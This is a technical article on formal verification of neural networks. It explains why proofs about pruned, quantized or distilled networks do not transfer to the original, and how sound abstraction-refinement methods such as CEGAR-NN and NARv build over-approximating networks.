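# Pruning, distillation and sound abstraction in neural network verification

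## What a verifier proves and how networks are made smaller

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Testing cannot establish this, because a region usually contains far more points than any test run can check. Proofs get harder to find as networks grow, so people often give the verifier a smaller network instead. They may prune the trained network, round its weights, train a small network to imitate it, or build a coarse version whose outputs provably cover the original's. Whether a proof about the smaller network implies anything about the original depends on the method used.

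### The network and the question

Much of the field works with feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers and never loop back. Each hidden layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Writing v₀ for the input x, a hidden layer computes

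vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

and the output layer does the same without the ReLU. The letter f stands for the original network, meaning the trained network before any reduction, and f′ for a compressed network that someone has made from it.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) includes an example network small enough to check by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and computes f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), so an input of 3 gives 3 and an input of −3 gives 6.

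A verification question combines a network f with a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. In the formulation Li and Li (2025) use in *MUC-G4*, it asks whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. P defines the input region, Q defines the acceptable outputs, and together they form the property. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates Q. The property holds if no counterexample exists, so tools print "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for a property they have proved and "sat" for one they have refuted. Notation differs between papers. Elboher and colleagues, for example, use Q for the bad outputs, so comparing two results requires checking what Q means in each.

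The most common property is local robustness, which holds if the predicted class of a correctly classified image stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most some small ε. The standard test dataset is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a picture of a 7, the score for 7 must stay above the other nine scores for every image within this range, and a counterexample is any image in the range for which another score equals or exceeds it. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of that one picture, so proving robustness for a hundred test images does not establish it for another.

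The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype built from 45 small networks has become the field's best-known benchmark. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the networks were introduced to save space, replacing a 2 GB lookup table with less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One rule is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which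 cannot rule out a bad advisory between the simulated points.

Their results also show that a correct verifier can flag acceptable behaviour if the property is badly chosen. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier found that 35 networks broke this rule, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advisory.

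### Why the question is hard

A ReLU is either active, passing on a positive input unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero for a negative input. If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to one linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver could quickly settle a property made of linear conditions. A neuron is unstable if its input can take either sign within the region, and the verifier may have to consider both of its states. A neuron that keeps one state throughout the region is stable and adds no cases.

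Each unstable neuron can therefore double the work. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the worst case as 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs. For one ACAS Xu network, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every case.

Verification is easier in practice than in the worst case. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, first ignores the ReLU constraints, then repairs them one by one, and splits a neuron into its two states only when repeated repairs fail. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds computed along the way fixed the state of all the rest. Even so, one ACAS Xu property took about four and a half days of computing over 41 networks, with about 1.5 million splits, and the search timed out on four more networks. General-purpose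 solvers did much worse. On eight simple properties with a four-hour limit, the commercial solver Gurobi finished only three. According to its logs, it was quick when it needed no case splits and ran out of time when it did.

### Bounds, soundness and completeness

A verifier uses bounds to fix a neuron's state without a split, and interval bounds take the least computation. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input and pushes both through the network one layer at a time. A positive weight keeps the two limits in order, a negative weight swaps them, and a ReLU raises any negative limit to zero.

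When the toy network's input x lies between −1 and 1, the input to each hidden neuron also lies between −1 and 1, so both neurons are unstable. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the interval calculation bounds f(x) between 0 and 3. The true maximum is 2, at x = −1. The bound is too high because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, although one needs a positive x and the other a negative one. The range from 0 to 3 is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot.

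That bound still proves that f(x) never exceeds 3.5, but it is too loose to prove that f(x) never exceeds 2.5, which is also true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that methods of this kind prove a claim when they succeed but leave it undecided when they fail. Here, splitting the region at zero solves the problem. The bound becomes 0 to 1 for x from 0 to 1, and 0 to 2 for x from −1 to 0, which proves that f(x) never exceeds 2.5. Both neurons are stable on each half. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits where they are too loose, and computes them again.

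*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verification algorithm as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. For someone relying on a proof, the most important part of soundness is that the verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete. The French verifier PyRAT's developers, in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe their tool as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". Even a complete verifier may return "unknown" if it has a time limit.

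Soundness is also easier to establish for an algorithm than for the program that runs it. Reluplex, for example, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said that their checks on rounding error increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

### What verifiers handle in 2026

The best public measure of what verifiers can handle is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every verifier on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It runs branch and bound on graphics processors, using linear bounds, which are tighter than plain intervals. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

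| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | fully connected, for MNIST and two other image sets | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 s on average | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional, with residual connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | convolutional, with residual connections | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
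| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu questions, which once took days, within two minutes each. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table and has a perfect score, but some of its questions let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are roughly two thousand times smaller, with two or three layers and an accuracy near 60%, yet the winning tool failed to solve more than a third of their questions. The percentages on CIFAR-100 and the transformers are lower than they might have been because the proposers removed questions that a basic bounding method could settle. For text, the competition offers a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes sentence embeddings precomputed by a larger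 language model, which the proof does not cover.

Verifiers can also run out of time on ordinary-looking problems. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions unanswered for one set of image classifiers, even though these had been trained specifically to be provably robust.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The organisers gave it no penalty there, though it drew ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT's transformer results may well be right, but a benchmark with almost no false properties cannot confirm that. The competition now includes a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN drew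 one penalty on it.

### Ways to make a network smaller

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little. Weight pruning removes single connections by setting their weights to zero. The aim is to save memory and computation while preserving accuracy, which is measured on a finite set of test inputs. The pruned network keeps the original's neurons, and one can list exactly which connections were removed. However, pruning does not provide a limit on how much the outputs change on other inputs. It also may not help a verifier much, because zeroing a weight leaves the ReLUs in place unless a neuron loses all its connections, so the number of possible cases can stay the same.

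Neuron pruning removes whole neurons with all their connections, which reduces the number of ReLUs. The aim is again to preserve test accuracy. Li and Li point out that every neuron left in f′ has a natural counterpart in f, which a verifier can use if it has already examined the original network. But this correspondence does not guarantee that the two networks' outputs match, because a removed neuron that was inactive on every test image may be active elsewhere in the region.

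Quantization stores a network's numbers at lower precision, typically as integers instead of floating-point values. In Li and Li's illustration, a weight of 1.24 becomes 1.2 and one of −2.35 becomes −2.4. The goal is to make the network smaller and faster with little loss of accuracy. A quantized network is tied more closely to the original than a pruned one, because it keeps every neuron and the rounding error of each weight is known. But quantization does not itself include a calculation of how those errors add up by the last layer. Low precision also does not make a network easy to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 had a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with nearly all their weights at plus or minus one, the extreme of low precision. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no entrant proved any of the properties.

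Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original network, the teacher, on the training inputs. Often the student is also trained to match the correct labels. The student may have a different number of layers and a different design, so its neurons need not correspond to anything in the teacher. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) conclude in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* that distillation can shrink a network a great deal but loses all connection to the original. They also conclude that without a formal link, verifying a distilled or pruned network does not help verify the original.

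Abstraction, in the sense used here, builds a smaller network such that a proof about it also holds for the original. (The textbook also counts interval bounds as an abstraction, though they yield no smaller network.) Elboher and colleagues merge neurons under rules which ensure that the smaller network's single output is at least as large as the original's on every input, f(x) ≤ f′(x). If a verifier then proves that f′(x) never exceeds a limit c, the original cannot exceed c either. The construction ignores test accuracy, so the abstract network might be hopeless as a replacement for the original in use. The aim is to cover the original's behaviour with as few neurons as possible. However, f′ may exceed the limit on an input where f does not, which is called a spurious counterexample. The usual response, called refinement, is to split some of the merged neurons apart again, which makes the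 network larger and more precise, and then rerun the verifier.

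## Deciding which network the proof must cover

A verifier's proof applies only to the network it was given. If that network, f′, is a pruned or distilled copy of a larger network f, proving a property of f′ does not prove it of f, even if the two behave almost identically. "Almost identically" usually means that they agree on a test set or differ little on average, but the property concerns every input in the specified region, including any on which they disagree.

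### A two-neuron example

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9).

The property is that the output never exceeds 1.2. The second neuron outputs zero until x passes 0.9, which is 90% of the range, so a pruning rule that looks for rarely active neurons would remove it first. A rule based on weight size might keep it because it has a weight of 5. Removing it leaves f′(x) = ReLU(x), which equals x on this range and never exceeds 1. Any verifier can immediately prove the property for f′, whose maximum is 0.2 below the limit. But the original network violates the property, since f(1) = 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Above x = 0.9 it computes 6x − 4.5, which exceeds 1.2 once x passes 0.95.

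The pruning would look harmless in ordinary checks. For inputs spread evenly over the range, the two outputs differ by 0.025 on average, while the average output is about 0.5. There is a 36% chance that twenty random test inputs all miss the stretch where f breaks the limit. If no test input is above 0.9, the two networks agree exactly on the whole test set. More testing would expose this error, because there is only one input and the bad stretch covers a twentieth of its range. But a network that takes MNIST images has 784 inputs, and the part of a region where a rarely active neuron matters can be far too small for random sampling to hit.

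### What a result on the small network implies

A different one-neuron network, g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x), does support conclusions about f. The graph of f rises from 0 to 1.5 and bends upwards, so it never goes above the straight line between its endpoints, which is the graph of g. This makes g an over-approximation of f for any property that sets an upper limit on the output. g is a poor imitation of f, with an average gap of 0.225, nine times that of the pruned network. But if the limit were 1.6, a verifier could prove that g never exceeds 1.5, which means that f stays below the limit too.

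With the limit at 1.2, g fails. At x = 0.9, g outputs 1.35 but f outputs only 0.9, so this counterexample is spurious. At x = 1, both networks output 1.5, so the counterexample is genuine. Running the input through f is enough to tell the two cases apart.

A proof about the pruned network f′ can also support a proof about f when combined with a bound on the difference between the two networks. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, state the goal as showing that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region. In the example, the difference is 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), which is never more than 0.5. Since f′ never exceeds 1, f never exceeds 1.5. This is enough to prove a limit of 1.6 but not 1.2, which is only 0.2 above the bound on f′, while the difference can be as large as 0.5.

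For a classifier, the bound must be doubled, because the correct class's score can fall by the full amount while a rival's rises by the same amount. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for pruned networks. Here τ is the difference bound, and the margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. If the pruned network's smallest margin in the region is above 2τ, the original is robust. If it is −2τ or lower, the original is not robust. Between those values, the result on the pruned network does not determine whether the original is robust.

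| Relation of the small network to the original | A proof on the small network | A counterexample on the small network |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It over-approximates the original | The original satisfies the property | It may be spurious, so run the input through the original |
| (b) It is a compressed network with a proved difference bound | The original satisfies the property if the margin is large enough to absorb the bound; otherwise the question stays open | The original violates the property if the violation is large enough to absorb the bound; otherwise run the input through the original |
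| (c) It is a compressed network without a difference bound | Nothing follows for the original | Nothing follows until someone runs the input through the original |

Pruned networks usually belong in row (c). Paulsen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the evidence that compression techniques preserve accuracy was only empirical. *SimCert* (2026) still describes empirical evaluation as the norm for pruning. By contrast, it says that existing differential verification tools can usually analyse the loss from quantization, because most quantization methods leave the architecture unchanged.

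Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, state the logic of row (a) as a rule with two premises: the abstract network satisfies the property, and if it does, the original does too. They warn that "a proof over the abstract network alone is insufficient", and they want a separate, machine-checkable proof of each premise, since the program that builds an abstraction can have bugs just as a verifier can. The invalid inference includes the first premise, applied to the small network, but relies on the two networks' resemblance in place of the second.

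### Similar accuracy, different properties

Trained networks show the same effect as the contrived two-neuron network. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, pruned an MNIST classifier from 112 hidden neurons to 55 and then retrained it. Accuracy fell only from 0.982 to 0.975, but robustness, measured with a standard attack, fell from 0.322 to 0.204. A network with the same sparsity-encouraging training but no pruning scored 0.353, so the preparation for pruning does not explain the drop. An attack can miss counterexamples, so these figures may overstate how robust each network is. Removing weights instead of neurons raised measured robustness slightly on MNIST, and the pattern roughly reversed on a dataset of clothing images. Accuracy alone could not have predicted whether robustness would rise or fall, or by how much.

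Properties other than robustness can shift in the same way. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They computed how much the predicted score could differ between two students identical except for gender. The mean test error was between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision, but the largest possible gender gap was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits.

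Perfect agreement on a finite set of examples does not prove equivalence either. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes an attempt to explain parts of a transformer with short symbolic programs, through an intermediate surrogate model. One program for quotation marks and one for brackets both matched all the examples used to fit or select them. A solver then certified the bracket program as equivalent over an entire bounded domain, but found a counterexample for the quotation-mark program.

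### From a validated original to its compressed version

A team can also make this mistake in reverse, by verifying the original network, compressing it for a phone or an embedded chip, and assuming that the proof still holds. This may be more dangerous, because the network in use is the one without a proof. Li and Li warn that compression can introduce security problems that the original did not have, and that even the subproblems a verifier solved for the original may not apply to the compressed network.

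Giacobbe and colleagues measured both directions on one MNIST classifier with 890 neurons. They checked the original with Reluplex and each quantized version with a verifier that follows its integer arithmetic exactly. Each pixel could change by only one or two grey levels. Some checks timed out, so 244 images had a result for every network. The original classified 94.7% of those images correctly.

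| Bits | Accuracy of the quantized network | Original robust, quantized network not | Quantized network robust, original not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 6 bits, 61 of the 223 robustness proofs for the original were false for the quantized network. Much of that probably reflects ordinary misclassification, which a test set would have revealed, since accuracy fell by 21 points. The 10-bit row is more instructive. That network was slightly more accurate than the original on these images, and one proof still failed to carry over. (On 244 images, 0.4% is a single image.)

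The last column shows the mistake described at the start of this section. The 6-bit network was robust on 170 images, but the original was vulnerable on eight of them. An engineer who verified the 6-bit network and drew conclusions about the original would have been right about 95% of the time on this benchmark. That is a good record for a test, but the engineer could not have known which eight results were wrong.

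Higher precision does not always bring a quantized network's behaviour closer to the original's. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network was robust but the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. They also built a small network that is robust with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable with two. A proof of robustness at one precision therefore does not cover higher or lower precisions.

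Even a little rounding can make a network violate a property. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives an example in which a network's output must be at least 2.7. In exact arithmetic, the input (0.749, 0.498) gives 2.745, which satisfies the property. After quantization to a lower precision, the network no longer satisfies it. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) concludes more generally that verification methods for standard networks are not sound for quantized ones.

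### Is a proof without a link of any use?

Chau and colleagues write that without a formal link between the two, verifying the smaller network is "of no use to verifying the original one".

A proof that a reduced network is robust does not by itself establish that the original is robust, even when it is. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, which a verifier could prove robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The experiment reduced the network by merging neurons that behaved alike on sample inputs. After a 19.4% reduction, the verifier proved the smaller network robust on 196 images in 34 minutes, but none of those proofs carried over to the original because the bounds linking the two networks had become too loose. With a 14.7% reduction, the method transferred 195 proofs to the original in 36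 minutes.

Even those 195 depend on the assumption that the distance between merged neurons, which the method measures on a finite set of inputs, holds throughout the region around an image. If it doesn't, the transferred proofs are invalid. Two neurons can agree on every sample and still differ between samples. In the two-neuron example, if every sample were below 0.9, the second neuron would look identical to one that never fires.

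A counterexample on f′ can still be useful for f, because it is a specific input that can be checked by running f on it once. If f violates the property there, the property is false for f. If the limit in the two-neuron example were 0.98, both networks would break it at x = 1, where the pruned network outputs 1 and the original outputs 1.5.

Searching a simpler model for failures is an established technique. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, from a recurrent network and check it against the property being verified. This lets them find small counterexamples quickly.

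Giacobbe and colleagues found that, on images where both networks were vulnerable, between 80% and 94% of the attacks found on the original also fooled the quantized version. These percentages come from only 13 to 20 images at each precision, and they measure transfer from the original to the compressed network, the opposite of what a search on f′ needs. They still suggest that counterexamples found on f′ are worth trying on f, since doing so takes negligible computation. A search on f′ that finds nothing gives no assurance about f. In the example, the original network has an interval of counterexamples at a limit of 1.2, although the pruned network has none.

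### Warnings without a known case

Like Chau and colleagues and Elboher and colleagues, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* explicitly warns against the inference. It calls its surrogate route weaker than building the verified program into the model, because the proof concerns the surrogate or a finite set of comparisons with the original. It also says it has not verified the language model end to end.

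We know of no clear published case of this mistake. Guidotti and colleagues use similar wording when they argue that their pruned networks do not differ substantially from the originals in accuracy and robustness. But they use that argument to show that the pruned networks are worth certifying and deploying, and they do not extend the certificates to the originals. Chau and colleagues suggest that errors measured on data might one day allow a tighter transfer than their proved error bound, which they consider not yet very practical. Such a transfer would lack the formal link that they themselves require. The evidence shows that the inference is invalid, but not how often people rely on it.

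### Choosing what to prove

The choice depends on which network will be in use when the property must hold. If the original will stay in use but is too large to verify, an abstraction of it is suitable, although refining the abstraction can restore much of the size it was meant to remove.

If the compressed network will replace the original, the proof should cover the final compressed version. Whether the original also has the property no longer matters for safety in use. If a team prunes, verifies and then quantizes, its proof covers the pruned network but not the quantized one that will run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even with the final weights, verifying the theoretical network and verifying the deployed one are different problems, because hardware and software affect the arithmetic.

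A difference bound is worth proving when both networks matter. A company might run the original on its servers and a compressed copy on customers' devices, or it might have an approved original and need to show that the new version stays close to it. The bound applies only in the region where it has been proved, and it must be small compared with the margins. In the example, a correct bound of 0.5 was too large to prove a limit of 1.2, and no tighter bound could have helped because the original violates that limit. Someone who will keep running the original and wants a smaller network only so that the verifier can finish gains no proof about the original from pruning or distilling unless they also prove such a bound.

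## Building a smaller network that over-approximates the original

Elboher and colleagues' method builds an abstraction automatically by merging neurons. Later papers call it CEGAR-NN, after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique used elsewhere in formal verification since about 2000.

### Reducing the property to one output

CEGAR-NN handles only properties which state that one output y never exceeds a limit c. Other properties need extra neurons at the end of the network. Suppose a network has three outputs, and y₂ must never exceed either of the other two. One adds the neurons t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Since z is above zero exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃, the property becomes "z never exceeds 0". For the robustness of a digit classifier, the same method takes one extra neuron for each of the nine other classes.

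With this form, the abstraction, written f̂ from here on, only has to err upwards: f(x) ≤ f̂(x) for every x in the region.

### Labelling the neurons

Merging changes the values of neurons, so the method labels each neuron by its effect on the output. A neuron is labeled "inc" if raising its value, with the rest of its layer unchanged, never lowers the output, and "dec" if lowering its value never lowers the output. Many neurons in a trained network fit neither label, because they raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The method splits such a neuron into copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and therefore the same value, but each copy keeps only some of the outgoing connections.

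Labelling starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards. A neuron's inc copy keeps its positive weights into inc neurons and its negative weights into dec neurons, and its dec copy keeps the rest. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, give the example of a neuron with weights of 2 and −1 into two inc neurons and 4 into a dec neuron. Its inc copy keeps the 2, and its dec copy keeps the −1 and the 4. Each connection is kept in exactly one copy, so the relabelled network computes the same function as the original.

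Splitting neurons by label makes the network larger before merging can make it smaller. Elboher and colleagues label each neuron as inc or dec and also by the sign of its outgoing weights, so one neuron can become up to four copies. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. Liu and colleagues use only the inc and dec labels, so their networks at most double in size.

### Merging neurons with the same label

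Any two neurons in the same layer with the same label can now merge. For two inc neurons, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the larger bias. For two dec neurons, it takes the smaller weights and the smaller bias. In both cases, each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

Merging two inc neurons cannot lower the output. Suppose their values are v₁ and v₂, and their replacement has value v. If the values entering the layer are never negative, larger weights give a larger sum, so v is at least as large as both v₁ and v₂. Suppose also that the old neurons fed some neuron in the next layer with weights u₁ and u₂. That neuron used to receive u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and now receives (u₁ + u₂)v. If it is an inc neuron, u₁ and u₂ are positive or zero, so it receives at least as much as before. If it is a dec neuron, they are negative or zero,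 so it receives at most as much as before. Neither change can lower the output. A symmetric argument covers merging dec neurons. The reasoning applies to each merge in turn, so merging can continue until every layer has a single neuron for each label.

The condition that incoming values are never negative always holds after the first hidden layer, because ReLUs never output negative numbers, but it can fail at the first hidden layer, because the network's own inputs may be negative. For example, both neurons in the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) are inc, and merging them gives 3·ReLU(x). At x = −1 the merged network outputs 0 but the original outputs 2, so the merged network does not over-approximate the original. Shifting the input so that its range starts at zero makes the merge sound, but the result can be loose. For x between −1 and 1, substituting u = x + 1 before merging gives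 3·ReLU(u + 1), which outputs 9 at x = 1, where the original outputs 1.

### The loop of verifying and refining

Once the abstraction exists, the method runs as a loop:

1. Run the verifier on f̂. If it proves the property, the loop ends.
2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run that input through f. If f violates the property too, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, split one or more of the merged neurons and return to step 1.

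The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), for x between 0 and 1, has a maximum of 1.5, so the property is true for a limit of 1.6. Both neurons feed the output through positive weights, so both are inc. Their incoming weights are both 1, and their biases are 0 and −0.9. The merged neuron therefore has weight 1 and bias 0, and its outgoing weight is 1 + 5 = 6. The merged network is f̂(x) = 6·ReLU(x), which has a maximum of 6.

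A verifier will reject this abstraction, perhaps returning x = 1 as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because f(1) is only 1.5. Splitting the only merged neuron restores the original network. The verifier then proves the property on that network, which it could have done without the abstraction.

The loop ends if each run of the verifier ends, because the loop only splits merged neurons and, in the worst case, restores the original network. If the verifier is sound and complete, so is the whole procedure.

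The method uses heuristics to choose how far to merge at the start and which neuron to split. Elboher and colleagues compared merging as far as possible with a more cautious rule, which samples some inputs and stops merging when f̂ violates the limit on one of them. They expected the cautious rule to do better, but full merging was almost always faster on ACAS Xu. To choose a split, they run the spurious counterexample through both networks. For each original neuron, they multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and split off the neuron with the largest product. One split may not be enough to remove the counterexample. These choices affect how long the loop takes, but not whether its proofs are valid.

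### Freezing a neuron instead of merging it

Merging did badly in the example because it treated a neuron that is active only above 0.9 like one that is active everywhere. Liu and colleagues add a second operation, Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the region for an inc neuron and its lower bound for a dec neuron. It is then folded into the next layer's biases, so the neuron can be removed.

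In the example, the second neuron outputs at most 0.1, so it adds at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the network's output. Freezing it at that maximum gives f̂(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5. Its maximum is 1.5, which proves the limit of 1.6 with one neuron and no refinement. The abstraction is 0.5 too high for every x up to 0.9, but exact at x = 1, where the original comes closest to the limit.

Plain interval bounds would also have proved this property, since they give a maximum of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Freezing every neuron in the example is the same as computing these bounds. In a larger network, Freeze can apply this coarse calculation to some neurons while the verifier treats the others exactly.

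Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, computes bounds for all neurons once, on the original network. It repeatedly picks the neuron with the smallest typical value, estimated as the midpoint of its bounds, and either merges or freezes it, depending on which seems to lose less accuracy. Refinement needs more care here because undoing these steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

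### Early results

Elboher and colleagues tested merging with Marabou, a complete verifier built on the Reluplex algorithm. They checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours for each of the 90 queries. Marabou solved 35 queries alone and 58 with merging. On the queries solved both ways, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The abstractions that resolved the queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the original networks. Elboher and colleagues presume that these larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

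Of 900 robustness questions, Marabou with merging settled 805, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. On the questions that both versions settled, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

Liu and colleagues obtained larger gains on harder questions. They used an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, 25 questions at each of four perturbation sizes, and a ten-hour limit. At the smallest perturbation, Marabou settled every question with or without NARv, but took 100 seconds on average with it and 60 without. At the largest, NARv with Marabou settled 20 of the 25 questions and Marabou alone settled 7. Planet, another complete verifier, settled all 100 questions without NARv, and adding NARv cut its average time by 54% to 78%.

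Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu robustness, with a one-hour limit. At the largest perturbation, NARv settled 886 of 900 questions, while the better of two CEGAR-NN settings settled 327. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons. NARv's final abstractions averaged 229, and CEGAR-NN's averaged 884. They attribute this largely to CEGAR-NN's initial fourfold increase in network size.

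### Saving work between rounds

The basic loop starts the verifier from scratch after every refinement, even though the network has barely changed. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a way to reuse some of the verifier's work from earlier rounds.

Suppose neurons v₁ and v₂ have been merged into an inc neuron v, and the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with v active. After v is split back into v₁ and v₂, the verifier can skip all cases in which both are active. A counterexample in one of those cases would also be a counterexample on the coarser network, whose output is at least as high. It would also make v active, since v's input is at least as large as that of v₁ or v₂, and the verifier has already ruled out such counterexamples. The shortcut is valid only if the verifier has made matching case splits in the rest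 of the network, so it must check several conditions before using it.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu questions with a two-hour limit, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The verifier also visited 21.5% fewer states. However, the extra bookkeeping took 82 seconds on average, out of a total of 885. The method also requires changes to the verifier's code, whereas the original loop works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

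Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the limit as well as the network. In their example, the original network computes 34x for inputs between 20 and 21, and the merged network computes 70x. The original's output never exceeds 714, below the limit of 800. The merged network's lowest output is 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. But because 1,400 is 686 above the original's highest output, the limit for the merged network can safely rise by 686, to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, which proves the property.

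CEGARETTE-NN finished 2,674 of about 3,200 questions, compared with 1,618 for CEGAR-NN, although it did worse on one of the three MNIST networks (529 against 595). Much of this gain may come simply from computing bounds on the original network before merging anything. Let l be the lower bound on the abstraction's output and u the upper bound on the original's. When the limit rises, it becomes c + l − u. Every output of the abstraction is at least l, so the abstraction can stay within the new limit only if u is no greater than c. In that case, u alone proves the property of the original. In the example, the calculation that gives 686 first has to establish the bound of 714, which is below 800.

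| Method | Questions | Compared with | Settled by the comparison | Settled by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (CEGAR-NN) | 90, ACAS Xu safety | Marabou alone | 35 | 58 |
| Merging (CEGAR-NN) | 900, ACAS Xu robustness | Marabou alone | 893 | 805 |
| Merging and freezing (NARv) | 100, MNIST robustness | Marabou alone | 69 | 95 |
| Merging and freezing (NARv) | 48, CIFAR-10 robustness | Marabou alone | 16 | 34 |
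| Residual reasoning | 1,080, ACAS Xu | Merging alone | 955 | 978 |
| Raised limit (CEGARETTE-NN) | about 3,200, ACAS Xu and MNIST | Merging alone | 1,618 | 2,674 |

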